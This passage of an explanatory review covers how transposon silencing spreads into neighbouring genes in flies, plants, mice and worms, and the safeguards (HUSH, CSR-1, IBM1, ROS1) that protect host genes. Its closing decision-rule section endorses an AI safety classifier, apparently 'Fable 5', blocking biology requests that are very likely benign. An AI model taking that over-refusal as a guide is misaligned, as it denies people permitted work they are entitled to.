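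Plants can also extend small RNA production into neighbouring sequences, but silencing may spread without it. Eichten, Ellis and colleagues (2012), in *Spreading of Heterochromatin Is Limited to Specific Families of Maize Retrotransposons*, examined maize plants with a defect in the enzyme that makes the double-stranded RNA. DNA methylation spread as far from transposons in these plants as in normal ones. In flies, by contrast, Lee and Karpen found that marks spread further from transposon families with more piRNAs against them.

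### Visible cases

Biologists noticed some effects of silenced transposons long before they could map chromatin. In one line of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a retrotransposon lies at the end of the gene *bonsai*. DNA methylation covers both the transposon and the gene, and plants with the silenced gene are stunted. *Arabidopsis* has an enzyme, IBM1, that removes H3K9 marks from genes, but it does not prevent every case of this spread. In muskmelons, a transposon near *WIP1*, a gene that promotes male flowers, causes the gene to become methylated, and the plant produces female flowers.

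In the best-known animal case, silencing a transposon protects the nearby gene instead of harming it. Some mice carry a retrotransposon of the IAP family upstream of *agouti*, a coat-colour gene. When the transposon is active, its promoter switches the gene on in the wrong places and the fur turns yellow. Silencing the transposon keeps the coat its usual brown, so genetically identical mice range from yellow through mottled to brown, depending on how fully their cells have silenced it. These mice show that a transposon's chromatin can control the gene beside it.

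### How far silencing reaches

Individual cases are weak evidence of how common spreading is. To measure it across a genome, researchers use antibodies to pull out DNA attached to marked histones, then sequence it. A high level of marks around a transposon could mean that the marks spread from it, or that it landed in chromatin that was already closed. The best studies therefore compare the same place in the genomes of two strains, only one of which has the transposon there.

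Choi and Lee put the average spread of silencing marks at about 100 DNA letters in *Arabidopsis*, 1,000 in maize and 4,000 to 5,000 in mice and flies. Some of the difference may come from the methods used. In some cases the marks extend more than 20,000 letters. Nikitin found that almost every human gene has transposons within a distance similar to the average spread in mice.

Lee and Karpen compared two strains of *D. melanogaster* from North Carolina. Of 419 insertions present in only one of the strains, 54.2 percent had significantly more H3K9 methylation beside them than the same site in the other strain. The marks reached 4,500 letters on average, but the standard deviation was just as large, so the distance varied widely between insertions. The furthest marks reached 20,000 letters, where the measurements stopped.

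In a larger study, *The epigenetics effects of transposable elements are genomic context dependent*, Coronado-Zamora and González (2025) examined 2,235 insertions in five European fly strains, measuring three parts of the adult body separately. They found that 816 of the insertions raised H3K9 methylation nearby in at least one body part.

| Sample | Insertions with more H3K9 methylation nearby | Average reach in DNA letters |
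|---|---|---|
| Whole embryos (Lee and Karpen) | 54.2 percent of 419 | 4,500 |
| Ovary (Coronado-Zamora and González) | 576 of 2,235 | 3,760 |
| Gut (Coronado-Zamora and González) | 305 of 2,235 | 2,830 |
| Head (Coronado-Zamora and González) | 140 of 2,235 | 1,880 |

Spreading is most common in the ovary, where piRNAs are abundant. Coronado-Zamora and González link the low figure for the head to lower activity of the *Su(var)3-9* gene there, as the mass action model would predict. The embryo and adult figures are not directly comparable because the studies measured slightly different versions of the H3K9 mark and used different strains.

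Spreading also depends on the kind of transposon. In maize, Eichten and colleagues examined 144 retrotransposon families and found that methylation spread from only 49, usually over 800 to 1,200 letters. The other 95 families had little effect on the DNA beside them, although the transposons themselves were heavily methylated. The team also compared two maize strains at 668 places where only one strain had a transposon from the families with the clearest spreading. Methylation differed between the strains at about a third of these places, and in over 95 percent of those it was higher in the strain with the transposon. Where methylation did not differ, the transposon may have landed in DNA that was already methylated, or the methylation may have remained after the transposon was lost.

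In flies, retrotransposons with long repeated sequences at both ends tend to increase the silencing marks around them the most. Full-length copies also have stronger effects than damaged ones in several of the genomes Huang's team studied, so new insertions put genes at particular risk. *Transposable elements as drivers of genome evolution in Drosophila virilis* reports that, in another fly species, the youngest full-length copies lie disproportionately in open chromatin, where most genes are.

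### How one transposon silenced *Mps1* and another restored it

In the flies that lose *Mps1* in their egg cells, silencing spreads to this gene, which the animal needs, from a transposon fragment inside the neighbouring gene *alt*. The fragment comes from a retrotransposon called *Doc*. It has lost its first 827 letters, including its promoter, so it can't start its own transcription. But it faces the same way as *alt*, so whenever a germ cell transcribes *alt*, the RNA includes a stretch of *Doc* RNA. The fly already makes many piRNAs against *Doc*, and Miller and colleagues propose that these bind the *alt* RNA and bring silencing proteins to the site.

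The *Tirant* insertions that gave follicle cells immunity had to be in reverse orientation to produce antisense piRNAs. Germ cells in the *Mps1* flies already have antisense piRNAs against *Doc*, and these can target the forward-facing *Doc* copy.

After the piRNAs have bound, the cell treats the region as a piRNA cluster. It transcribes both strands, continues past the signals that normally end transcription, and cuts the RNA into piRNAs instead of using it to make proteins. Transcription continues from *alt* into the neighbouring gene *Mps1*, which is transcribed towards *alt*, and then into the next gene, *CG7524*. All three genes are silenced. The cell also makes piRNAs from a fourth gene, *CG14322*, but that gene stays active, perhaps because its promoter is further away.

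The team measured gene activity in embryos less than two hours old. Embryos this young have barely begun to transcribe their own genes, so nearly all their RNA comes from the mother's germ cells. To measure the harm, they counted how often the X chromosomes failed to separate properly in meiosis. The failure rate was about 0.1 percent in control flies and 24 percent in flies with *Doc* on both copies of the chromosome.

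| Insertions in *alt* | *alt* | *Mps1* | *CG7524* | X chromosomes failing to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Active | Active | 2 of 1,813 |
| *Doc* | Silent | Silent | Silent | 182 of 748 |
| *Doc* and *Hobo* | Silent | Active | Active | 1 of 557 |

The last row comes from a search for mutations that would repair the defect. Researchers treated the flies with a chemical that causes mutations and found seven stocks in which the chromosomes separated normally again, although *Doc* was still there. Miller and colleagues sequenced five of these stocks and found that all five had the same new insertion of a second transposon, *Hobo*, near the start of *alt*. The chemical had not changed any DNA letters near *Mps1*.

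*Hobo* seems to work by cutting the *alt* RNA short. It contains sequences that look like signals to end transcription, and the team found more RNA just before *Hobo* and much less after it. With *Hobo* in place, the cell rarely transcribes as far as *Doc*, so *Doc* piRNAs have little to bind. *Hobo* might have started its own cluster, but the flies have about ten times fewer piRNAs against *Hobo* than against *Doc*. *alt* stays silent, and *Hobo* alone would probably harm the fly by silencing *alt*. It helps only because *Doc* had already silenced it.

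The rescue also suggests that this kind of silencing is all or nothing. *Mps1* returned to full activity even though the number of piRNAs from the gene fell only about threefold when *Hobo* inserted.

Silencing acts only on the chromosome copy that carries *Doc*. A fly has two copies of this chromosome, one from each parent, and small differences in their DNA show which copy an RNA came from. In flies with *Doc* on one copy, *Mps1* was silent on that copy and active on the other. The piRNAs from *Mps1* can move around the cell and could in principle bind RNA from either copy, but they evidently do not silence the normal one. *Mps1* is silenced because the DNA around *Doc* turns into a cluster, and the normal copy has no *Doc* to start that conversion. Miller and colleagues therefore regard the *Mps1* piRNAs mainly as a sign that silencing has happened.

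The conversion needs Deadlock, one of the proteins that germ cells use to transcribe clusters. When the researchers disabled the gene *deadlock*, *Mps1* and *alt* became active again on the copy with *Doc*. This shows that *Doc* does not physically damage *Mps1*, since the gene works once the piRNA machinery stops treating it as part of a cluster. Disabling *deadlock* does not help the fly, however, because flies without working Deadlock are sterile.

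The silencing does not depend on which parent supplied the affected chromosome. Miller and colleagues crossed the strains in both directions and found the same *Mps1* activity in the daughters each time. A mother's *Doc* piRNAs may still help start the silencing in her offspring, but her *Mps1* piRNAs do not silence the gene on a normal chromosome.

Miller and colleagues suggest that natural selection adjusts how far transcription continues past a transposon. Transcribing farther may help keep the transposon silent, but it exposes more of the surrounding genes to silencing.

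### Evidence from wild populations

A single laboratory strain can't show whether the spread of silencing matters in nature, so population studies look at how common each insertion is. Flies or plants with a harmful insertion leave fewer descendants, so the insertion stays rare, while a harmless one can become common by chance. If spreading does harm, insertions that spread silencing marks should be rarer than others.

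*Epigenetic silencing of transposable elements* (Hollister and Gaut, 2009) was the first paper to describe silencing as a trade-off, because it reduces the number of new transposon copies but also disturbs the genes beside existing ones. Choi and Lee summarise the evidence, which came from *Arabidopsis*. Genes near heavily methylated transposons were less active, methylated transposons lay further from genes than unmethylated ones, and rare insertions were more likely to be methylated. All three patterns are consistent with selection removing silenced transposons that lie too close to a gene.

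Transposons might also settle more easily near genes that are already quiet, which could explain the patterns. *The Role of piRNA-Mediated Epigenetic Silencing in the Population Dynamics* (Lee, 2015) addressed this in *D. melanogaster* by comparing flies with and without a transposon near the same gene. Of 469 genes with a transposon within 1,000 DNA letters in some of the flies, 48 were significantly less active in females that had the transposon, compared with about 23 expected by chance. The insertions might still have reduced activity by breaking a control sequence instead of spreading silencing marks.

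Lee also checked whether piRNAs that match host genes could explain the marks on those genes. Genes matched by more piRNAs did not have more H3K9 methylation, but genes near transposons did. This suggests that the misplaced marks come mainly from spreading rather than from piRNAs targeting the genes directly.

Two years later, Lee and Karpen looked for their North Carolina insertions in flies from Zambia, near the species' ancestral home. Fewer than a third were present there, and those were rare. Silencing marks were more likely to spread from the insertions absent in Zambia, and they spread further. The correlation between how far an insertion's marks spread and its frequency was only −0.15, so most of the variation in frequency remains unexplained. The correlation stayed negative after the researchers accounted for differences between transposon families, though it was not always statistically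 significant, and local recombination rates could not explain it.

The age of an insertion is harder to account for, because a new insertion is rare whether or not it does harm. If transposons lose their marks as they age, young insertions would be both rarer and more heavily marked even without selection. Length can also confound the comparison, because long transposons spread silencing more strongly and cause more chromosome rearrangements. Huang and colleagues allowed for length and compared insertions only with others of the same family. In 18 of 23 comparisons, insertions with stronger marks were less common, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. Few individual comparisons were statistically significant, because most families had fewer than 30 copies.

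The same team found that, among closely related species, those with stronger silencing marks around their transposons had fewer transposons in open chromatin. A genome that spreads more silencing may therefore lose transposons faster, because selection removes the flies that carry them. *Blessing or curse* uses a mathematical model to show how this could help keep transposon numbers stable. The comparison covered only six species, so it is weak evidence on its own.

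### Do the neighbouring genes lose activity?

The case for harm would be much stronger if marks on a gene reliably reduced its activity, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lee and Karpen found an excess of genes with more marks and lower activity beside a transposon, but mainly in one of their two strains. Some genes had more marks and higher activity.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with eight genomes from their six species. In every genome, genes near strongly marked transposons carried more H3K9 methylation themselves. But gene activity was almost unrelated to the strength or reach of the marks. The team also compared the same genes with and without a transposon in two strains each of *D. simulans* and *D. yakuba*, and again the marks had no detectable effect on activity. The researchers stress that these are averages, so a few genes could still be strongly affected.

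Part of the reason may be that transposons can also activate genes. Sundaram and Wysocka (2020), in *Transposable elements as a potent source of diverse cis-regulatory sequences*, report that transposons supply about a quarter of the active control DNA across 127 human cell types and tissues, although most transposons are silent in any one of them. Coronado-Zamora and González found 345 fly insertions that raised a chromatin mark associated with active genes. In a comparison across the genome, the genes that transposons boost can cancel out those they silence.

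*IAP retrotransposons contribute to the transcriptional diversity of the murine placenta* (2026) describes an experiment in the mouse stem cells that form the placenta. Researchers attached a KRAB domain to a protein and guided it to IAP elements. This partly silenced the elements, and genes within 10,000 DNA letters of the main targets became less active than genes near other IAP elements. Silencing a transposon can therefore lower the activity of nearby genes, but it is difficult to tell whether the silencing marks spread into those genes or the genes lost a boost that the IAP elements had been giving them.

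Choi and Lee also suggest that the results are weak because selection has already removed the worst cases. An insertion that strongly silences an important gene will be so rare that a study of a few strains is unlikely to include it. Laboratory breeding makes such insertions even harder to find. Researchers often inbreed flies until both copies of each chromosome match, and if two copies of an insertion do serious harm, the line may die out before anyone can study it. The *Doc* insertion beside *Mps1* is harmful only in two copies, so a wild fly could carry one copy without any visible effect.

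The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because finding no strong effects would be consistent with it. A direct test would measure the effects of new insertions before selection acts on them. Shpiz and colleagues provide limited evidence of this kind from a transposon found in only one of their strains. Two genes inside the region where it triggered small RNAs were strongly repressed in the ovaries. Three other genes near transposons could also have been affected but showed no significant change.

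The larger 2025 study, by Coronado-Zamora and González, found clearer effects than earlier work on flies. They attribute this to measuring each body part separately, since whole animals mix tissues in which a transposon has different effects. Of the insertions that raised H3K9 methylation, 606 had an active gene within reach of the marks. Gene activity changed significantly for 340 of these, and for 238 of the 340 the gene became less active in at least one body part. Insertions that lowered a gene's activity were also more likely to be rare. This is expected if they are harmful, but they would also be rare if they had arrived recently.

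By these figures, most of the 606 insertions had no detectable silencing effect on a gene that their marks had reached. For some strains and tissues, the researchers could not tell whether the marks or the insertion itself had changed the gene's activity. *A Pan‐TE Map Reveals the Important Role of Transposable Elements* (2025) has the same problem in rapeseed. Genes with transposons inside them were more methylated and less active, but an insertion inside a gene can disrupt it without methylation.

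Coronado-Zamora and González looked for features that predict which insertions change a neighbouring gene. They found that four features did not: how far the marks spread, how strong the marks were, the transposon's length, and its position relative to the gene. They conclude that the surroundings matter as much as the transposon.

Huang and colleagues compared the two sides of each transposon and found that, in several genomes, silencing marks stopped sooner on the side facing a very active gene. The difference was clearest when the transposon lay near the gene's promoter, and it disappeared beside genes with low activity. Active genes carry chromatin marks that can counteract heterochromatin, and these may limit the spread.

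## How genomes protect their own genes from silencing

Very active genes can sometimes stop heterochromatin from spreading into them, but many genomes also have more specific protections. Human cells have a silencing system that targets a feature most host genes lack. Worm germ cells keep small RNAs copied from their active genes, which seem to shield those genes from piRNAs. In plants, silencing marks often land on active genes, and an enzyme removes them.

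### HUSH and the intron rule

The piRNA and KRAB zinc finger systems recognise particular sequences, so they work best against transposons that have invaded the genome before. A zinc finger protein that binds a new transposon well takes several million years to evolve. Vertebrates have another system, HUSH (human silencing hub), which can silence a sequence new to the genome straight away. It also works in mature tissues, whereas the other two are mostly active in germ cells and early embryos.

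HUSH consists of three proteins. Periphilin binds RNA while the cell is still transcribing it, MPP8 binds histones that carry the H3K9 mark, and TASOR holds the other two together. The complex brings in SETDB1, the enzyme that the KRAB system also uses to methylate H3K9, and MORC2, which compacts the chromatin.

HUSH targets long, transcribed stretches of DNA without introns. Retrotransposons and retroviruses fit this description, but most human genes do not, because they have many long introns.

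In *Genome surveillance by HUSH-mediated silencing of intronless mobile elements*, Seczynska, Bloor and colleagues (2021) established the rule using test genes in human cells. Each test gene coded for a fluorescent protein and carried an extra stretch of DNA. The team compared how brightly the protein glowed in normal cells and in cells without working TASOR. If it glowed more brightly without TASOR, HUSH had been silencing the gene.

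The first test genes carried the protein-coding part of the retrotransposon LINE-1, and HUSH silenced them at most of the sites where they landed in the genome. HUSH also silenced the test genes when the team replaced the LINE-1 sequence with others, including intronless copies of human genes and the gene for Cas9, a bacterial protein. Human cells have no history of invasion by Cas9, so HUSH can't depend on a memory of earlier invaders.

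LINE-1 has two protein-coding stretches, ORF1 and ORF2, and the team used both to work out what HUSH responds to.

| Extra DNA in the test gene | Does HUSH silence it? |
|---|---|
| ORF2 (4,000 letters) | Yes |
| ORF2 in reverse | No |
| ORF1 (1,000 letters) | No |
| Four copies of ORF1 in a row | Yes |
| ORF2 and an intron from a human globin gene | No |
| ORF2 and the same intron, mutated so that the cell can't remove it | No |
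| ORF2 and a non-intron sequence that the cell does remove | Yes |

Sequences of up to about 1,000 letters usually escaped silencing, although some short pieces of ORF2 did not, probably because of their composition. ORF2 RNA contains about twice as much A as U, and HUSH silenced A-rich sequences more strongly. Reversing ORF2 swaps these proportions, and the reversed version escaped even though the cells still made a full-length RNA from it.

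The intron results are more surprising, because the protection must come from something about the intron itself rather than from the many proteins that cells use to remove introns. Introns that the cell could not remove protected the test gene from HUSH at least as well as normal ones, while a non-intron sequence that it removed efficiently gave no protection. Longer introns generally protected better, and deleting an intron from a test gene already in the genome caused HUSH to begin silencing the gene.

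Seczynska and colleagues suggest two explanations. Proteins that bind introns may compete with periphilin for the RNA, or the transcription machinery may slow down in long exons and give HUSH time to attach. Lehner adds that introns are rich in T and poor in A on the relevant strand, the reverse of the pattern that attracts HUSH. No experiment has yet settled the question.

HUSH also needs its target to be transcribed. A LINE-1 test gene without a promoter gained far fewer H3K9 marks than an otherwise identical one with a promoter. This is why HUSH does not target the many old LINE-1 copies in the human genome that have decayed and no longer produce RNA.

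This kind of detection would be hard for a retrotransposon to evade, because it would have to carry long stretches of non-coding DNA through every round of copying, while selection favours compact elements. Many primate viruses related to HIV evade it by making a protein that destroys TASOR, though HIV-1 does not.

### Host genes that fit the description

Some host genes also lack introns. LINE-1's enzymes occasionally copy the RNA of an ordinary gene back into DNA, which produces an intronless version elsewhere in the genome. Biologists call this copy a retrogene if it still works and a processed pseudogene if it doesn't. Seczynska and colleagues found HUSH and H3K9 marks on transcribed copies of both kinds, but not on the original genes, which have introns.

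They also found that periphilin clearly bound RNA from 17 percent of intronless genes, 20 percent of processed pseudogenes, and 5 percent of genes with introns. Most of the bound genes with introns had an exon longer than 2,000 letters or belonged to the zinc finger family. One example is *BRCA2*, a gene known for its role in breast cancer. Lehner reports that one of its exons is 3,400 letters long and that HUSH places H3K9 marks only on that exon.

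By this measure, more than 80 percent of intronless genes escape HUSH. Some may be too short or contain too little adenine. Lehner thinks others have evolved a way to avoid it, perhaps by exporting their RNA from the nucleus quickly, but the details are unknown.

Some of HUSH's silencing of host genes is useful. The protocadherin genes, which help make neurons distinct from one another, have unusually long first exons, and HUSH partly represses them. Mice that lack MPP8 or MORC2 in the nervous system express these genes more strongly and have abnormal brains. HUSH also marks clusters of KRAB zinc finger genes, and Lehner suggests that the marks may stop similar genes in a cluster from recombining.

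Other effects are harmful. Certain mutations in *MORC2* make HUSH overactive in neurons and are associated with Charcot–Marie–Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder. Too little HUSH activity is worse, at least in mice, whose embryos die about a week after fertilisation without TASOR or periphilin. HUSH also interferes with gene therapies and laboratory experiments, which often use intronless copies of genes to save space. Seczynska and colleagues found that it represses most such copies longer than about 1,500 letters. Adding an intron can reduce this repression.

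### HUSH binds many genes that it does not silence

Spencley, Bar and colleagues (2023), in *Co-transcriptional genome surveillance by HUSH is coupled to termination machinery*, came across HUSH while working with *Sox2*, a highly active gene in mouse embryonic stem cells. An enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts the gene's activity, lies about 100,000 letters away. The region between them is a gene desert, meaning it has no known genes or control sequences.

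The team attached a green fluorescent tag to one copy of *Sox2* and a blue tag to the other. They then deleted most of the desert between the green copy and its enhancer, which left the enhancer only 1,000 letters from the gene. The green copy fell silent while the blue copy stayed on, although the team had expected the deletion to make the green copy more active.

To find out why, researchers disabled about a fifth of the mouse's protein-coding genes, one at a time, and looked for cells that turned green again. The genes they found included those for MPP8 and SETDB1. Disabling TASOR also reactivated the green copy. H3K9 marks had built up on the gene and its enhancer only in the shortened copy.

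The team found that HUSH was already on *Sox2* and its enhancer in normal cells, without any H3K9 marks. Across the whole genome, they found 15,555 sites with TASOR, 9,803 of them without H3K9 marks. The marked sites contained mostly young transposons, while the unmarked ones contained active host genes, including histone genes, which have no introns. Nearly three quarters of the unmarked sites overlapped a place where transcription ends.

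The two groups of sites also reacted differently when the team removed HUSH. RNA from the marked sites increased, as expected when silencing stops. RNA from the unmarked sites initially decreased, so HUSH was not repressing them, but its role there is unknown.

Spencley and colleagues propose that HUSH travels with the transcription machinery and collects where the machinery slows down, especially in long exons and at the ends of genes. HUSH binds much less DNA in cells without WDR82, a protein that helps end transcription. Silencing would then need a further trigger, such as a combination of A-rich RNA, missing introns and abnormal stop signals. Lehner suggests that the unmarked sites may attract HUSH but stay below the threshold for silencing.

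The deletion at *Sox2* had removed the gene's normal stop signal along with the desert. When the team deleted 590 letters around that signal and left the desert in place, H3K9 marks appeared and the gene fell silent in some cells. *Sox2* has no introns, which may have left it close to the threshold for silencing. Its protein-coding sequence was intact, so a change outside a gene can be enough to make HUSH silence it. The researchers have shown this switch only at *Sox2* and have not identified the exact trigger.

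### Worm piRNAs can match almost any gene

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* makes more than 15,000 different piRNAs. These tolerate mismatches at most positions and need a close match only from the second letter to the eighth, according to the review *Function and Evolution of Nematode RNAi Pathways* (Almeida, Andrade-Navarro and Ketting, 2019). A given run of seven letters appears about once in every 16,000 letters of random RNA, so an RNA of 1,000 letters would contain hundreds of matches to the 15,000 piRNAs. Binding requires more than a match at those seven letters, but worms accept much looser matches than flies.

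Loose matching lets the worm silence transposons it has never encountered, but it also puts nearly every gene in the germ cells at risk. Mistakes could be severe because worms amplify the silencing signal. Once a piRNA has bound an RNA, enzymes use that RNA as a template to make many antisense RNAs, called 22G-RNAs because they are 22 letters long and start with G. Some of these bind the Argonaute protein HRDE-1, which carries them into the nucleus and shuts down the matching gene.

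Mistaken silencing could also last for many generations. Ashe, Sapetschnig and colleagues (2012), in *piRNAs Can Trigger a Multigenerational Epigenetic Memory in the Germline*, used a fluorescent test gene that was silent because it matched one of the worm's piRNAs. They bred worms that had the test gene but could not make piRNAs. In some crosses the gene came back on. But in 11 strains in which the gene had first passed through several generations of crosses to other worms, it was still off when last checked, between 16 and 24 generations later. Disabling NRDE-2, a protein required for silencing in the nucleus, switched it on again.

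### A licence for the worm's own genes

CSR-1 is another Argonaute protein, and it carries 22G-RNAs that match active germ-cell genes. Under the licensing model, these small RNAs record which genes the worm normally uses, whereas a fly's piRNA clusters store fragments of transposons that invaded the genome in the past. Almeida and colleagues describe the outcome for any RNA as a balance in which the cell silences the gene if piRNAs dominate and keeps it active if CSR-1 dominates. For an AI filter, a measure comparable to CSR-1's record would be a list of approved users, such as verified biologists.

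Worm genes have a second form of protection in their DNA. Many genes that are active in germ cells contain short runs of A and T at regular intervals, mostly in their introns. Worms tend to silence a foreign gene, such as the one for green fluorescent protein, even if it does no harm. Adding these AT-rich sequences to the gene's introns can prevent the silencing. Introns therefore protect genes in both worms and humans, though the mechanisms appear to differ. Few organisms outside *Caenorhabditis* have the AT-rich pattern.

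These experiments also point to weaknesses in how genomes protect their genes. A list of familiar genes does not protect a harmless new one, and a sequence that protects any gene containing it could in principle protect a transposon too.

Worms inherit small RNAs from both parents, which help direct silencing to the right targets. Almeida and colleagues discuss experiments in which offspring inherited neither piRNAs nor any other information about what their parents had silenced. Offspring that could still make 22G-RNAs were sterile, because HRDE-1 and related proteins began to silence the worm's own genes, which CSR-1 normally protects.

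### Does CSR-1 really license genes?

Most of the early evidence for licensing came from genes that researchers had inserted into worms, so it was unclear whether natural genes needed CSR-1. Some earlier work found that natural genes remained safe from piRNAs without it. CSR-1 can also cut RNA, so it could silence the genes it is supposed to protect. Studies disagreed on whether its target genes became less or more active without it.

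Singh, Cornes and colleagues (2021), in *Translation and codon usage regulate Argonaute slicer activity*, suspected that some of these contradictions came from comparing worms at different stages of development. Worms with defective CSR-1 start making eggs late, which changes the activity of many genes. The team therefore sorted larvae of the same stage, before any had eggs, and compared normal worms with two mutants, one without CSR-1 and one whose CSR-1 could not cut RNA. If CSR-1 protects genes without cutting their RNA, only the mutants without CSR-1 should lose the protection.

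In normal worms, CSR-1 carried small RNAs against 4,803 genes. Disabling its cutting ability removed many of these small RNAs but had little effect on the genes. Of the 1,536 targets that lost at least half their small RNAs, only 119 produced at least twice as much RNA as before. The cutting seems to serve mainly to make more small RNAs, and it noticeably represses only a few genes.

In worms with no CSR-1 at all, transcription also fell in a subset of its target genes, just over half of them related to egg production. These genes were unaffected in worms whose CSR-1 was present but could not cut. In the worms without CSR-1, HRDE-1 also bound more small RNAs targeting these genes, as expected under the licensing model if piRNA silencing takes over when CSR-1 is missing.

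This is good evidence that CSR-1 protects some natural genes, but most of its targets stayed active without it. The protected genes also didn't have especially many CSR-1 small RNAs, which is hard to reconcile with a simple competition between the two pathways. Singh and colleagues found that CSR-1 makes most of its small RNAs from RNA that the cell translates inefficiently into protein. The number of small RNAs against a gene therefore partly reflects how easily the cell can translate the gene's RNA, and is a poor guide to how much protection the gene gets.

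In *piRNAs initiate transcriptional silencing of spermatogenic genes during C. elegans germline development*, Cornes, Bourdon and colleagues (2022) also tested the idea on a single sperm gene that piRNAs normally silence. They added short hairpins to the gene's RNA and changed CSR-1 so that it would bind them. With CSR-1 held at the end of the RNA, the worms made more of that RNA and kept making it in parts of the gonad where it is normally absent. CSR-1 had no such effect when the hairpins were in an intron, which the cell removes early. This shows that CSR-1 can protect a gene when a lot of CSR-1 is bound to its RNA, although the artificial attachment was about ten times stronger than normal.

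*Ascaris*, a large parasitic roundworm that separated from *C. elegans* some 365 to 400 million years ago, complicates this account. It has no piRNAs or PIWI proteins, but Zagoskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Small RNA pathways in the nematode Ascaris in the absence of piRNAs* that it does have CSR-1, which is its most abundant Argonaute protein and carries small RNAs that match the worm's genes. If CSR-1 licenses genes in *Ascaris*, it does not do so to protect them from piRNAs.

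CSR-1 might protect genes in *Ascaris* from something other than piRNAs. Two other Argonaute proteins in the worm switch between targeting repeated DNA and targeting genes as it develops, so its genes may still need protection. But Zagoskin and colleagues inferred the role of CSR-1 from the RNAs it carries and did not test what happens without it. CSR-1 may have originally adjusted gene activity and only later, in the ancestors of *C. elegans*, started protecting genes from piRNAs.

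### Genes that piRNAs silence usefully

The sperm gene in the attachment experiment is one of hundreds that worm piRNAs silence as part of normal development. Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites that make sperm briefly as larvae and then have to turn off their sperm genes to switch to making eggs.

Cornes and colleagues found that transcription at least doubled in 1,419 sperm genes, 55 percent of the total, in young adult worms without a working PIWI protein. Other researchers had attributed this to an indirect effect, since the mutants still had plenty of small RNAs against sperm genes. But the team showed that many of those small RNAs are associated with CSR-1. The ones attached to HRDE-1 were concentrated near places where piRNAs are predicted to bind the sperm genes' RNA, and this concentration disappeared in the mutants.

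The timing fits as well. Early on, while the worm is using its sperm genes, CSR-1 carries many small RNAs that target them. Later, CSR-1 carries fewer of these RNAs and HRDE-1 carries more. Worms that can't silence the genes in time start making eggs late and have fewer offspring. Males are also less fertile, because their sperm often fail to form the foot-like extension they need to crawl to an egg.

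Silencing of a host gene by piRNAs is therefore not always harmful, and calling it a false positive requires showing that the organism would do better with the gene switched on. In the fly experiments with swapped piRNA proteins, the researchers counted host genes that became less active. Some of that repression may have been useful, although the extra repression by the foreign proteins is still more likely to be an error.

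### Removing silencing marks from plant genes

*Arabidopsis* relies on correcting genes after silencing marks have reached them. In plants, these marks reinforce each other because one group of enzymes methylates H3K9 where the DNA is methylated, and another methylates DNA where H3K9 is methylated. Once this loop has started in a gene, it can continue without a transposon or small RNA.

The enzyme IBM1 breaks the loop by removing H3K9 marks from genes that the cell is transcribing. *H3K9 methylation regulates heterochromatin silencing through incoherent feedforward loops* (Yabe, Kamio and colleagues, 2024) reports that mutants without IBM1 consistently gained these marks on about 400 active genes in the first generation and on 3,395 by the third. The plants also grow more deformed and less fertile with each generation.

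The number of affected genes suggests that misplaced silencing is a constant risk in plants, and that healthy plants show little of it because IBM1 keeps removing it. A survey of normal plants would therefore underestimate how often the silencing machinery marks genes by mistake.

Even without IBM1, most of the marked genes are not fully silenced. H3K9 marks repress a gene partly through the enzyme LDL2, which removes a different histone mark that helps keep genes active. Only 722 of the 3,395 marked genes clearly lost that second mark. Plants lacking both IBM1 and LDL2 develop much more normally than plants lacking only IBM1, so most of the visible harm from H3K9 marks depends on LDL2.

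Yabe and colleagues looked for what protected the other genes and found a second safeguard. In some genes, H3K9 marks attract an enzyme called ASHH3, which adds another mark typical of active genes, and this mark prevents LDL2 from acting. The H3K9 marks therefore trigger both silencing and a defence against it, an arrangement engineers call an incoherent feedforward loop. Whether a gene is silenced seems to depend on how much of the protective mark it starts with. Genes with a lot of it attract more ASHH3, while genes with little are more likely to be silenced.

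Each safeguard partly compensates for the loss of the other. Plants lacking only ASHH3 looked fairly normal, and plants lacking only IBM1 took several generations to deteriorate, but those lacking both were badly deformed and almost completely sterile in the first generation.

Neither safeguard identifies genes as such. IBM1 acts on transcribed DNA, so it can also remove silencing marks from an active transposon. It mostly helps genes because a plant's transposons are usually silent already. HUSH does the opposite and silences only transcribed DNA, so it needs the intron rule to spare most genes. The risk from ASHH3 appears small. When the team made plants rebuild their silencing from scratch, the lack of ASHH3 increased DNA methylation on only 14 of about 3,500 transposon genes.

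### Feedback from heterochromatin

The plant also has to make the right amount of IBM1, which depends partly on heterochromatin within the *IBM1* gene. A long intron in the gene carries DNA methylation and H3K9 marks. Such marks usually hinder transcription, but here they help the cell transcribe the gene to its end. If the intron loses its methylation, transcription tends to stop inside it, and the shortened RNA can't produce a working enzyme.

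This creates negative feedback, in which heterochromatin supports the production of IBM1, an enzyme that removes heterochromatin marks from genes. When methylation falls, the plant makes less IBM1 and removes fewer marks.

This protection can fail because the amount of IBM1 depends on methylation in one intron, which is a poor guide to where the marks are in the rest of the genome. *Arabidopsis* mutants that can't maintain normal DNA methylation lose it from their transposons and also make too little IBM1. The feedback responds to a shortage of heterochromatin, but the drop in IBM1 lets silencing marks build up in genes while the transposons become active.

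*Arabidopsis* regulates the enzyme ROS1 in a similar way. ROS1 removes methylation from DNA instead of histones. It cuts out methylated letters so that the cell can replace them with unmethylated ones. It is especially important near transposons, where it helps stop methylation from spreading into neighbouring genes.

The *ROS1* gene has a transposon beside its promoter, and methylation near that transposon increases the gene's activity. When this methylation falls, the plant makes less ROS1 and so removes less methylation elsewhere. ROS1 can also demethylate this control region, which lowers its own production. In *IBM1*, the methylated region is in the middle of the gene and determines whether the RNA is complete, while the one in *ROS1* controls how often transcription starts.

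## Weighing misses against false alarms

The protections in human, worm and plant cells reduce the damage that silencing does to host genes but do not eliminate it. A cell or a safety classifier that acts on imperfect evidence will sometimes be wrong. How readily it should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The decision rule

Suppose an item has a probability *p* of being harmful. Missing a harmful item costs *M*, and suppressing a harmless one costs *F*, each compared with making the right decision. On average, letting the item through costs *p* × *M* and suppressing it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Suppression is the cheaper choice when:

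*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *F* ÷ *M*

The left side is the odds that the item is harmful. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to suppress any item with odds above 1 to 1,000, even though nearly all items close to that threshold are harmless.

Many of the body's defences seem to follow this rule. Nesse (2018) explains in *The smoke detector principle* that vomiting, pain and anxiety do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real danger, so a well-adjusted defence should produce many false alarms. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its safety margin for Fable 5, which blocks some biology requests that are very likely benign.

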